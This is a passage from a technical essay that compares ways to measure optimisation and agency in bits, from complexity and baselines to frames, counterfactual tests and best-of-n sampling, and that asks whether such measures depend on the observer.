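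A program that sorts a deck of cards has to move the deck's complexity somewhere else. It might keep a record of every card it moves, which somebody could use to restore the original order. If it erases the record, Landauer's principle implies that it warms its surroundings, and the missing information is then in the motion of the molecules there. On Altair's proposal, the deck has been optimised, but the deck, the computer and the room together have not. His own definition of optimisation as movement up an ordering allows the whole system to be optimised. If all we care about in a sealed room is the deck, the whole room moves up our ordering when the deck is sorted.

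The argument also works in the other direction, because we can output *y* by running the laws forwards from *x*. So when an ice cube melts in a sealed warm room, the room's exact state becomes hardly any more complex. The meltwater looks like any other water, but a short calculation would take it back to ice. Jaynes mentions a real case of hidden order, the spin echo that Erwin Hahn discovered. A collection of atomic spins with no overall magnetisation can suddenly and reliably develop a large one because of what the experimenter did to it earlier.

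Ebtekar and Hutter find an increase in entropy by rounding off the particles' positions and momenta, which discards the details needed to run the laws backwards. Jaynes objected to this kind of explanation in 1965, because the increase comes from the rounding and depends on how we choose to do it. Rounding groups states into cells, and Ebtekar and Hutter allow only groupings in which the present cell gives the same probabilities for the future as the entire past would. This is a condition on the system's behaviour, not on what anyone knows, but they say physicists don't yet know when real systems satisfy it, even approximately.

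### A magician's deck

A more basic problem with complexity as a measure of optimisation is that it ignores what anybody wants. A magician might spend half an hour putting a shuffled deck into a jumbled order he has memorised, so that he can name any card from its position. By Yudkowsky's measure, with a uniform baseline, this is 225.6 bits of optimisation, but the deck's complexity is about the same as before. Putting the deck in the order of a new pack would have lowered its complexity but made it useless to him.

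The obvious repair is to measure complexity given the preferences. We supply the ranking of orders to the computer for free, and ask how much longer the program must be to output the deck. The magician's order now needs only an instruction to print whatever ranks first. More generally, if *r* orders rank at least as high as the one he achieves, we can specify it by its place in the ranking, which takes about log₂ *r* bits. Most of those *r* orders have no much shorter description, so for a typical starting deck the fall is

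log₂ (52!) − log₂ *r* = log₂ (52! ÷ *r*)

This is Yudkowsky's optimisation power with a uniform baseline, so the repair gives the right number in typical cases, but only by returning to the measure we were trying to replace.

It fails in the other cases. Given the ranking, printing the worst order takes as short a program as printing the best, so someone who put the deck in the worst order would get full credit. The order of a new pack also has a short description, however low the magician ranks it. We could correct this by always using log₂ *r*, but then the measure would no longer use the shortest program.

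Another possibility is to follow Ebtekar and Hutter in treating knowledge as part of the physical system. The magician's memory and the shuffled deck each take about 225.6 bits to describe, or 451.2 bits together. Once he has set up the deck to match the order in his memory, one description covers both, so the total falls by half, and we don't have to supply his preferences separately. But the total would fall by the same amount if he abandoned his planned order and memorised the deck as it lay. We therefore can't tell from the complexity of the pair whether he rearranged the cards or changed his plan.

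### Choosing a code to fit the goal

johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, avoids this problem by fixing the goal in advance and choosing a code to suit it. In Morse code, the common letter E is a single dot and the rarer Q takes four symbols. In general, the best code for a probability distribution gives an outcome with probability *p* a length of −log₂ *p* bits. The post uses two distributions. One describes how the world is likely to turn out, and the other, the target model, describes how we would like it to turn out. To optimise is to reduce the average number of bits needed to describe the world in the code that suits the target model.

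For example, if we want a house, we choose a target model in which a house is probable. Its code gives short descriptions to worlds with a house and long ones to worlds with a pile of timber, so building the house shortens the description. A commenter asked about a person who wants a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible, which makes the wall more complicated. The answer was to choose a code that gives smooth walls even longer descriptions. This is impossible with Kolmogorov complexity, which uses the same machine whatever the goal.

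Every utility function has a matching target model. We give each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility, and the length of its description is then

description length = a constant − utility

So minimising the average description length is the same as maximising expected utility. In the example of the room-tidying robot, we can give a tidy room a utility of 10 and an untidy one a utility of 0. The target model makes a tidy room 1,024 times as probable as an untidy one, so describing a tidy room takes about 0.001 bits and describing an untidy one takes about 10. As before, the chance of a tidy room is 1/2048 without the robot and 99% with it.

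| | Average description, in bits | Entropy, in bits | KL divergence from the target, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the robot | 10.00 | 0.01 | 9.99 |
| With the robot | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The last two columns add up to the first. The entropy measures how unpredictable the room is, and the KL divergence measures how far the room's probabilities are from the target model's. johnswentworth suggests that we can therefore think of an optimiser as making the world more predictable and more like its target. The robot makes the room slightly less predictable, because the room was more reliably messy before than it is tidy afterwards, so all the improvement comes from bringing the room closer to the target.

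The robot's contribution is the difference between the two averages, about 9.9 bits. But if we call a tidy room worth 20 instead of 10, which expresses the same preferences, the contribution becomes 19.8 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this criticism in general terms. One action's extra bits over another are just its extra expected utility, so multiplying the utilities by any number multiplies the bits by the same number. johnswentworth's post shows that the equivalence is exact, but not that it gives us a way to measure optimisation in bits. His measure meets five of the six conditions that mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel later wrote down, but fails invariance under positive scaling.

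johnswentworth acknowledges this freedom of scale in the post. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that real systems might determine the scale themselves. An agent that usually picks the better option, but sometimes picks a slightly worse one, reveals how large a difference has to be before it affects the choice. mattmacdermott agreed that this might be so, but asked how we would find the scale. Even if we could, it would be a fact about how carefully the agent chooses, and two agents that achieved the same result could have different scales.

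The commenter localdeity doubted that shorter descriptions correspond to anything like effort or benefit. In localdeity's example, it takes 100 bits to specify the state of the world, and someone dislikes a random quarter of the possible states and likes the rest equally. Fully satisfying this person shortens the description by only 0.42 bits, however much they hate the bad states. johnswentworth replied that the reduction should be small, because three quarters of the states are acceptable and the target is easy to hit.

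localdeity then proposed a wall of a hundred cubby-holes, in ten rows of ten, and ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. If the rocks are identical, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ arrangements, so each person is asking for 44 bits, but filling the top row takes more work. johnswentworth answered that we should include the rest of the world, since the energy spent on lifting rocks could have served some other purpose. But localdeity pointed out that the same energy could turn one huge die to a chosen face or a thousand small ones. By our calculation, that is the difference between 2.6 bits and 2,585. This seems right as an objection to treating bits as a measure of cost, though not to treating them as a measure of the target's size.

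This account also involves an observer. johnswentworth says in the comments that the distribution describing the world is an observer's model of it, or else a "God's-eye view". If the builder learns that her robot never fails, the average description length falls from 0.10 bits to almost nothing, and she gives the robot slightly more credit. She avoids Baker's puzzle because she is still comparing the room with how it would have been without the robot. The code affects only the units she uses to express the difference.

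## The view that optimisation is relative to a stated frame, not to a person

Someone had to choose a code to express the robot's contribution in bits. The other measures also need choices, such as a baseline, a set of starting states or a reference machine. One response to the puzzle is to accept this and write down the choices, which together make up a frame. On this view, optimisation is relative to the frame but not to the person who uses it. Two people who adopt the same frame should give the sorting program the same score, even if one wrote it and the other doesn't know how it works. Step (4) of the puzzle, the claim that the amount of optimisation doesn't vary with who is looking, is then true within each frame.

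The most developed versions of this idea measure agency or goal-directedness, so only part of each one carries over to optimisation.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's physical and intentional stances into two sets of models. A device model is a rule for how a system responds to its inputs, such as turning right at a wall. An agent model consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Each set predicts the system's behaviour by taking a weighted average of its members' predictions. If the two sets are equally probable to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

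P(agent, given the behaviour) = P(behaviour, given the agent models) ÷ [P(behaviour, given the agent models) + P(behaviour, given the device models)]

They tested this on a triangle that moves in four directions around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models react only to the cell in front of the triangle and to its last move, and the agent models head for one of the balloons but sometimes make mistakes. The table gives minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that each set assigned to a path, so a lower figure means a better prediction. (The paper uses natural logarithms.)

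| Path | Device models, in bits | Agent models, in bits | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Less than 1 in 200 million |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 99.9% |
| To the blue balloon by a slow route | 120.5 | 103.9 | 99.999% |
| 100 random steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | 8% |

Anyone who uses these models and sees the same path will get the same probability, whether or not they knew where the triangle was going. But the result depends on which models are in the two sets. The experimenters could make the triangle follow any list of moves. If we replace all the device models with the exact list for the magenta balloon, that single model predicts the path with certainty, and the probability that the triangle is an agent falls from 99.9% to about 1 in 80,000. So Baker's puzzle comes back if the frame includes someone's knowledge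 of the process.

Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective and accept that it reflects an observer's biases and background knowledge. However, their observer is mechanical, and its models and weights are all written down, so other people can repeat the calculation.

The result measures the strength of the evidence for an agent, not the amount of optimisation. A long, inefficient pursuit of a goal can leave less doubt that there is a goal than a short, efficient one. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but this path is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct route to the magenta balloon.

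### Better than a uniform guess

On the random path, both sets of models did worse than guessing. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have taken 2 bits a step, or 200 bits in total. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a uniform guess like this as its baseline.

They start with a utility function and a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. For every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. Each of these serves as a prediction of how a system with that goal and that level of competence would behave, and assumes nothing else about it. For a single decision, the score is then

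goal-directedness = the average of log₂ (predicted probability of the action taken) − log₂ (1 ÷ number of actions)

where the average is over what the policy actually does, and we use whichever goal-based prediction makes the score highest. If there are several decisions, we add up their contributions.

Suppose a policy always chooses the best of four actions. The prediction for a perfectly competent system gives this action a probability of 1, and the uniform guess gives it 1/4, so the score is

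log₂ 1 − log₂ (1/4) = 0 + 2 = 2 bits

Someone who knew in advance which action the policy would choose would also calculate 2 bits, because the formula compares two fixed predictions, neither of which is hers. If two of the four actions tied for best, the goal-based prediction would split its probability between them, and the score would be 1 bit. In the paper's example, a mouse can go towards cheese or away from it. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 1 bit, and if it does so 80% of the time, it scores about 0.28 bits.

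The formula also applies to the drive to the airport, where 27 of the 59,049 possible sequences of turns end at the right place. If the only goal is to arrive, a driver who always arrives scores log₂ (59,049 ÷ 27), or 11.1 bits. This is also his optimisation power with the wandering car as the baseline. A passenger who knows every turn and one who knows none both get this figure from the formula. So for a policy that always succeeds, in a world where the effects of actions are certain, goal-directedness is Yudkowsky's measure with a uniform baseline over sequences of actions. Goal-directedness also avoids the problem of scale in johnswentworth's measure, because doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged.

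MacDermott and colleagues also give the full 2 bits to a policy that always chooses the worst action, since such consistently bad choices are unlikely to be accidental, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives it 0. They mention that we could make such scores negative.

The score also depends on which actions we count. If we add four useless actions that the policy never takes, the policy will score 3 bits instead of 2, although its behaviour hasn't changed. We also have to choose what the goal can refer to. If it can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because we can always define the goal as taking the actions that the policy takes.

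An experiment in the paper shows how much this second choice can matter. The policy had to cross a grid to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the goal from one square along each edge to four. When they used the actual goal in the formula, the score fell as the task became easier. When they instead used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the policy's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares, as if only those squares were the goal. Optimisation power also falls as the target gets bigger, so it should behave like the first score. The second result doesn't carry over, because optimisation power takes the ordering as given.

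### What the mouse would have done

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that a method like Orseau's might class a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the method considers only what a system actually does. They define an agent as something that would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. The rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent by this definition.

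They also use a mouse as an example, this time in the middle of three squares and standing on ice. It ends up on the side it was heading for 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so by heading right the mouse gets it with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and by heading left it gets it with probability 0.3. If we put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and let the mouse learn this over many trials, it will start heading left. It should also start heading left if we leave the cheese where it was but make the mouse slip 75% of the time. Someone who could already predict every step of the mouse's usual behaviour would still have to ask what it would do in these cases, and could check her answer by experiment.

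A thermostat on its own fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

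This test gives a definite answer to the second form of Baker's worry, that the programmer did the optimising when she wrote the sorting code. If the command for swapping two cards did something else, the program would still give the same commands and leave the deck unsorted, whereas the programmer would have written different code. So the program isn't an agent by itself, but the program and the programmer together are. The test also gives the right result for Filan's liver, which would work the same way if it no longer affected his bank balance.

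However, the program may still be optimising, since it brings 52! orders of the deck to one, which the test isn't designed to measure. The test is still useful for finding which part of a system makes it aim at one target instead of another. Kenton and colleagues point out that Flint's definition doesn't specify which part of an optimising system is the agent.

### The price of computation

Treating a pattern in Conway's Game of Life as a chess player only saves calculation, so a Martian with unlimited computing power would not need to do it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the research programme of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, whose definition of agency takes computing resources into account. Under such a definition, a system can count as an agent when computing resources are scarce but not when they are plentiful.

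A calculation with invented figures, much simpler than Kosoy's definition, shows how this can happen. Suppose we have the starting board and want to describe how the pattern plays one move. The rule of Life takes 100 bits to state, and we have to apply it 10¹⁷ times. Describing the pattern as a player who wants to win takes 10,000 bits, for the rules of chess and a method of finding good moves, but only a billion steps of calculation. We then charge for both:

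cost = length of the description + price per step × number of steps

| Price per step, in bits | Cost using the rule of Life | Cost using the chess player |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 100,100 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| Nothing | 100 | 10,000 |

Talking about chess saves many bits at the highest rate per step, but not at the other two. This resembles Demski's spectrum, on which Alice's Vingean agency shrinks as Bob gets better at working things out. But Bob's position on the spectrum depended on his own abilities, whereas anyone can do the calculation for any rate. Even the Martian can work out that at 10⁻¹² bits a step the chess player saves about 90,000 bits, though it may not see why it should care about that rate.

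Orseau and colleagues faced the same issue when they considered using all computable device models, with longer programs getting lower weights. If the weights ignore running time, one of these programs can contain an interpreter that runs any agent model. The agent models can then never do better than the device models by more than the length of the interpreter, however long we watch. If slow programs also get lower weights, almost everything may instead start to look like an agent, because agent models are not penalised for the time their planning takes. The paper suggests counting the length of each goal twice to correct for this. This may work, but it is hard to see why the length should be counted twice rather than three times.

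A different problem, raised by a reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, is that Kosoy's measure might give some very agentic programs low scores because explicit optimisation algorithms are so simple. The sorting program seems to be an example. Its code is short and runs quickly, so describing it as something that wants a sorted deck saves us very little. But it would be odd to conclude that it does less to the deck than a long, badly written program with the same output.

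So counting computation seems to matter more for whether a goal is worth mentioning than for how much optimisation there is. But it does affect the measures based on description length. The limit on how much simpler a closed system can become assumes that the computation needed to run the laws of physics backwards doesn't count. If every step counts, the limit gets looser as time passes and no longer rules out a large fall in description length.

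### Four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can't measure agency without a frame. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work in philosophy and biology, and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on a choice we have to make separately.

An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. We can treat the stick as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. We could likewise draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers, and some of the quantities we use to describe the program would change. Measures of optimisation also need a boundary, because when a computer sorts a deck of cards, the deck becomes simpler but the whole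 system of deck, computer and room does not.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball doesn't. For this condition, Abel and colleagues rely on the method in *Discovering Agents*, which can find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another. Optimisation doesn't require the condition. Flint's ball still counts as a weak case of optimisation, even though gravity pulls it to the bottom of the valley.

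The condition that an agent must have a goal causes the most trouble, because we can find a goal for anything. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. A utility function that gives every outcome a value of zero is consistent with any behaviour. To exclude such cases, we need another principle, such as preferring simple goals or asking whether it is useful to mention a goal. This problem matters less for optimisation power, because the ordering of outcomes is one of its inputs. If the ordering ranks all outcomes equally, the baseline probability of doing at least as well is 1, so the rock and the sorting program both score 0 bits.

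Finally, an agent must adapt. A policy that always takes the same action in the same situation adapts in the sense that it responds to its inputs, but not in the sense of changing the rule it follows. We have to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation, just as people who measure convergence have to decide which disturbances count.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to these four choices, which they call arbitrary. They don't define a frame mathematically or give a formal proof, and they leave open how we should choose one. Their examples show that more than one choice is often reasonable. But "arbitrary" is too strong if it means that any choice is as good as any other. We can reasonably disagree about whether the stick belongs to the person, but nobody would draw the boundary around the stick and her left ear.

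### Horibe and Suzuki's alternative

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, look for agency in how a system organises itself. They require a system to compress its detailed state into a few large-scale variables of its own, which must then constrain the details. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* treats a rise in temperature as a sign that oxygen is about to run out, and turns down its genes for respiration in advance. When experimenters reversed the relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved to weaken this response. A rolling stone does nothing like this. According to Horibe and Suzuki, the governor that regulates the speed of a steam engine meets only half of the requirement, because the angle of its arms controls the valve but the governor doesn't compress any information.

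Horibe and Suzuki also describe two gaps. The internal gap is between what the system's organisation anticipates and what happens, and the system uses it to correct itself. The external gap is between the system's dynamics and an observer's model of them. This second gap seems to raise Baker's puzzle again, because an observer with a perfect model would apparently close it and so abolish the agency. They reply that even if the model matched the system perfectly, we would still have to ask how the system got its organisation. They therefore deny that large language models are agents, arguing that engineers set the models' objectives from outside, while bacteria generate their own.

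This makes agency depend on the system's history instead of the observer's knowledge. If a laboratory built a molecule-for-molecule copy of a natural bacterium to perform some task, the copy would behave exactly like the original, so it would be strange if only the original were an agent. Horibe and Suzuki also admit that the available measures of internal organisation are still external evaluations, and as their title suggests, they place agency at the interface between system and observer.

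History matters even less for optimisation, because the sorting program turns the same number of starting orders into one final order, whoever chose the target. But the idea that a system has variables of its own may help with a problem about convergence. The sorter scores 225.6 bits if we record the full order of the cards and 48.8 if we record only their colours. The program reads the rank and suit of each card, but not any scratches on it. That gives us some reason, independent of our interests, to record ranks and suits. We would still have to decide what to do about a program that reads information it never uses.

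### Velocity

The most obvious objection to the frame view is that the frame itself depends on an observer. Somebody has to choose the boundary, the set of models and how heavily to penalise computation, and people will choose what suits their own knowledge and purposes. The essay *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) takes this idea to its conclusion, and its main claim is that "the interesting part of agency is the observer". In its account, observers search through the parts of a system for one that reduces entropy, and describe it as an agent with a goal if this improves their predictions enough to justify the effort.

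A defender of frames can reply that velocity is also relative without being subjective. A passenger sitting on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not moving at all relative to her seat. We can't say how fast she is going until we choose a frame, but that doesn't make her speed depend on what anyone believes. Anyone who works out her speed relative to the track will get 100, whether they are on the platform or on the train. Similarly, the programmer can work out what the sorting program scores against a uniform baseline, even though she is certain that the deck will come out in order.

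This seems to be a good answer to Baker. Learning a train's timetable lets someone predict where the train will be, but it doesn't slow the train down.

The comparison is less helpful when people want to use different frames. To convert velocities relative to the track into velocities relative to the train, we subtract 100 from each, and the difference between any two stays the same. Nobody has found a rule like this for frames of agency. But if two people agree on the ordering of outcomes, a better outcome never scores fewer bits of optimisation power than a worse one, whatever baselines they use. They can still disagree about which of two tasks involved more optimisation. With a uniform baseline for the deck, sorting it scores 225.6 bits and tidying the builder's room scores 11. If the deck's baseline instead assumes that half of all decks arrive already sorted, sorting a deck scores at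 most 1 bit, which is less than tidying the room.

A frame for optimisation, unlike a frame in physics, can also contain someone's opinions. Marklund and colleagues, for instance, use the designer's uncertainty before she has thought the design through. We could just as well set the baseline to whatever the programmer expects after reading her own code. Everyone would then agree that the sorting program scores about 0 bits, but Baker's puzzle would return because the frame would include a particular observer's knowledge. So the frame must be stated and must also leave out anyone's forecast of what the process will do. Such a forecast can be hard to spot, since a device model that lists the triangle's exact moves looks like just another choice of model.

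## Whether any baseline is free of the observer's choices

It is easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard to get one in a desert. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* used this example to ask where baselines come from. If we count the possible outcomes and weight them equally, having a taco counts for the same number of bits in both places. To give more credit to the person in the desert, we need a baseline on which tacos are rarer there. But then we have to know how much rarer, and the commenter claimed that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". It requires working out what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

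The same commenter imagined two buttons. One brings about the best world you can conceive of, and the other gives you a taco. They are equally easy to press, but by Yudkowsky's measure pressing the first involves vastly more optimisation.

Even in Berkeley, it isn't clear which baseline to use. Suppose a woman there has a taco for lunch. One in four people on her street does so that day, one in forty in her state, and one in a thousand worldwide. All three frequencies are correct, but they give 2, 5.3 or 10 bits of optimisation power depending on the group we compare her with.

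The commenter who listed ways for the laws of physics to break disagreed with Baker, and thought that every measure of optimisation needs a counterfactual prior, meaning a distribution over what would have happened otherwise. Anyone who tries to do without one, in the commenter's view, will end up with something equivalent "while pretending it is 'objective'". Even counting the entries on the list involves choosing a baseline, because it gives each entry the same probability. If we split the entry in which the laws hold into a billion entries, according to tomorrow's weather, and rank them all equally at the top, a stone's score when the laws hold falls from 30 bits to 1.

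The other measures also contain something like a baseline. If we feed random bits to a computer, the probability of getting an object whose shortest program is *k* bits long is very roughly 2⁻ᵏ, so Kolmogorov complexity measures how improbable the object is as the output of a random program. Counting starting states weights them all equally, and the measure of goal-directedness compares a policy with a uniform guess. So the commenter seems to be right that we can't avoid choosing a baseline. But this alone doesn't bring back Baker's puzzle, which arises only if the baseline changes when somebody learns how the process works.

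### Forgetting the driver

Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, objected to how we construct the baseline. When Yudkowsky's friend drives him to the airport, the baseline treats the friend as turning at random, but Yudkowsky expects the turns to lead to the airport. If we sampled possible drives from his actual beliefs, they would all arrive on time, and the friend would get no credit for optimisation.

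To construct the random baseline, an observer has to forget that his friend is an agent and keep the rest of his beliefs as they are. Demski thinks it is often clear how to do this, but he suspects that any general procedure would need an "agency detector", because the observer has to identify the agent before he can selectively forget it. He concludes that the measure can check agents we have already located but can't locate them.

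In the simplified city from earlier, the passenger can keep his beliefs about the map and his beliefs about each turn, as long as he forgets that they are connected. A map reduces his uncertainty about the turns from 15.85 bits to 4.75, so it carries 11.1 bits of information about them, which equals the drive's optimisation power.

However, this method also gives a score to things that don't seem to be optimising anything. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a street is wet on exactly those days. If we break the connection between the two, the street would match the weather only half the time, so the street scores 1 bit a day. The calculation doesn't distinguish the street from the driver, though nobody would say the street is trying to match the weather.

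This matters more for Demski, who wants a theory that tells us where the agents are, than for Baker, who already knew which program he was asking about. But even after we have decided what counts as the agent, we have to choose what replaces it in the baseline. If the friend vanishes before the drive, the car stays where it is and the score is infinite. If someone who turns at random takes the wheel, the score is 11.1 bits, and if a taxi driver with the same destination does, it is 0.

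### Taking the process out

We could avoid choosing the baseline ourselves by removing the process and seeing what happens. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a case in which Filan is playing Go well and thinking hard about how to win. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if Filan dies, disappears or starts playing really bad moves.

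Suppose Shin would win this game 90% of the time. If Filan wins it himself, his score is

−log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits

If the substitute were someone who won only one such game in a thousand, the same win would count as 10 bits. If Filan's own chance of winning is 60%, removing him would make his side more likely to win. Defining a system as optimising for whatever would go worse without it then implies that Filan isn't optimising to win, and even suggests that he is optimising to lose.

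Scrambling the player's parts doesn't help. If we rearrange his atoms, no player is left and Shin sits down to play in his place. If we rearrange only his thoughts, so that he plays at random, Shin sees the moves and takes over.

Removing the process stops the score from depending on what the observer knows, but makes it depend on who is standing by. The figure of 0.15 bits would change if Shin were away, even if Filan had the same thoughts and played the same moves, so it is a poor measure of the optimising he does at the board. One could still defend it as a measure of how much difference he made, which his team might want to know before deciding whether to pay him.

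A commenter replied that the low score may be fair. If Filan wanted only for his side to win, he failed to pursue that goal by doing anything other than letting Shin play. If he wanted to win by himself, he was optimising for something else and may have done it well. But if we rank a win by Filan above a win by Shin, removing Filan makes the better outcome impossible, and his score rises from 0.15 bits to infinity.

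A further difficulty, according to the commenter, is that Filan doesn't know Shin is there. In the commenter's example, Alice has spent her life in a room with a button. The people outside have given her every possible proof that the button creates nice paintings, and she likes paintings, so she presses it regularly, but it actually destroys them. To avoid concluding that she wants to destroy paintings, we have to consider all the worlds in which she might have received this evidence and notice that in most of them the button does create paintings.

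"Most" again requires a probability distribution. The commenter thought we must either use one prior for all agents, which makes anyone with a different prior look silly, or somehow extract each agent's own. The second option would at least use beliefs that don't change when an observer learns something, but it doesn't work for the sorting program, which has no beliefs about cards.

### Freezing the response

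Bostock, another contributor to LessWrong, suggested leaving the process in place but preventing it from responding. We disturb something in the past, *p*, and see how much this changes something later, *f*. We do this once with the process *A* free to react and once with *A* doing exactly what it did in the undisturbed run. The measure is

Op(*A*; *p*, *f*) = −log (d*f*/d*p* with *A* free to vary ÷ d*f*/d*p* with *A* held fixed)

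Each derivative gives the change in *f* per unit change in *p*, for a very small change in *p*. If *A* cancels most of the disturbance, the first derivative is much smaller than the second and the score is high. If *A* doesn't depend on *p*, the derivatives are equal and the score is 0.

Bostock's example is a thermostat set to 25°C in a room that starts at 35°C. At each step, the thermostat records how far the room was above 25°C one step earlier, and the room cools by 1% of the thermostat's previous reading. After 1,000 steps the room is very close to 25°C. We now repeat the run with the room a thousandth of a degree warmer at the start. If the thermostat responds, our calculation shows that the difference shrinks by a factor of about 25,000. If it repeats its behaviour from the first run, the room ends up a thousandth of a degree warmer than before. The score is therefore

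log₂ 25,000 ≈ 14.6 bits

If the thermostat instead cools the room by 2% of its reading, the score is about 29.7 bits. Bostock also found that the score roughly doubled, and that large, regular temperature swings disturbing the room didn't change it.

This measure doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities. Someone who could predict the temperature at every step would also get 14.6 bits, so the measure avoids Baker's puzzle. A similar comparison works for the sorting program. If we record its moves for one shuffled deck and repeat them on all 52! starting orders, we get 52! different final orders, whereas we get only one if the program responds to the cards. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is 225.6, the same figure we got by counting starting states.

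Bostock's measure does better than removal when two processes do the same job. Suppose two of the weaker thermostats control the same room. If we remove one, the other still brings the temperature to within a thousandth of a degree of 25°C. If the target is to be within a tenth of a degree, each thermostat therefore scores 0 bits. If we freeze one instead, the other still responds, but the disturbance shrinks by 14.6 bits rather than 29.7, so each thermostat scores the difference, about 15.1 bits.

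It handles a substitute like Shin less well. A spare thermostat that switches on only when the room is a whole degree too warm won't respond to a disturbance of a thousandth of a degree, so the main thermostat keeps its 14.6 bits. But a more sensitive spare would switch on as soon as we froze the main one, lowering the main one's score. In Go, we would have to freeze Filan's moves while his opponent's varied. His replies would soon make no sense, and Shin would take over.

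We also still have to choose what to disturb, what to watch and where *A* ends. A cup of tea cools towards the temperature of the room, and a cup that starts slightly hotter ends up almost as cool. If we draw *A* around the flow of heat out of the cup, freezing that flow preserves the difference in temperature, so the flow scores well. A player piano that performs a difficult sonata perfectly scores 0, because it doesn't respond to anything. Since the formula uses only tiny disturbances, a thermostat that corrects a thousandth of a degree but breaks down at ten degrees gets the maximum score. These are all facts about the system that anyone can check, but finding out how well the thermostat copes with a heatwave requires a different test.

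### The best of eight

Some processes come with a baseline of their own. Suppose a program draws eight options at random, with replacement, and keeps the one that ranks highest. People do this with language models by generating several replies and returning the one that a scoring function rates best. The obvious baseline is a single draw, which is what the program would produce if it stopped after the first option. We need to know how the program works to find this baseline, and we don't have to imagine the program's absence or forget any of what we know about it.

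Let *u* be the probability that a single draw would do at least as well as a given option, so that the best 1% of options have a *u* of at most 0.01. If there are no ties, the *u* of a random draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It follows that −ln *u* has the same distribution as the waiting time for a radioactive atom to decay, if such atoms last one minute on average. Keeping the best of eight options means keeping the smallest *u*, which is like waiting for the last of eight atoms to decay. While all eight remain, the average wait for the next decay is an eighth of a minute. It is then a seventh, and so on up to a full minute for the last atom. The average total is

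1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 2.718

Dividing this by ln 2 gives the expected optimisation power in bits, about 3.92. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same reduction to exponential waiting times, which is due to Alfréd Rényi.

The KL divergence of the program's output from a single draw is much smaller. The best of eight has a probability density of 8(1 − *u*)⁷ at each *u*, whereas a single draw has a density of 1. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of their ratio:

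average of log₂ [8(1 − *u*)⁷] = 3 + 7 × average of log₂ (1 − *u*)

Here 1 − *u* is the share of options that the winner beats. The chance that all eight draws beat less than a share *v* of the options is *v*⁸, and from this we can work out that the natural logarithm of the winner's share averages −1/8. The divergence is therefore

3 − (7/8) ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.74 bits

The KL divergence between the best of *n* draws and the original distribution is log₂ *n* − (*n* − 1)/(*n* ln 2) bits. In natural units this is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees* gives as an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) points out that a simpler estimate, ln *n*, is too high by (*n* − 1)/*n* when each individual reply is rare. For eight draws, the simpler estimate gives 3 bits and the full formula gives 1.74.

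Ties reduce the true figure further. If the program prefers heads and picks the best of eight coin tosses, it gets heads 255 times in 256, but the divergence is only 0.96 bits.

| Number of draws | Expected optimisation power, in bits | KL divergence from one draw, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 3.92 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 6.84 | 4.58 |
| 1,024 | 10.83 | 8.56 |

The first row explains part of the gap. Optimisation power measures how rare a result was, so a single random draw scores 1.44 bits on average, which is the most that any process can average when scored against a correct forecast of it. KL divergence measures how much the program has changed the probabilities, and drawing once doesn't change them. When the number of draws is large, doubling it adds about one bit to both figures.

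A LessWrong commenter suggested describing any process as if it had picked the best of *N* random options, and estimating *N* from the result. For a result in the top fraction *u*, the most likely value of *N* is about 1/*u* when *u* is small. A 10-bit result is therefore what we would expect from picking the best of about a thousand random options. This gives Yudkowsky's bits a practical meaning, although a real process may reach the same result without trying that many.

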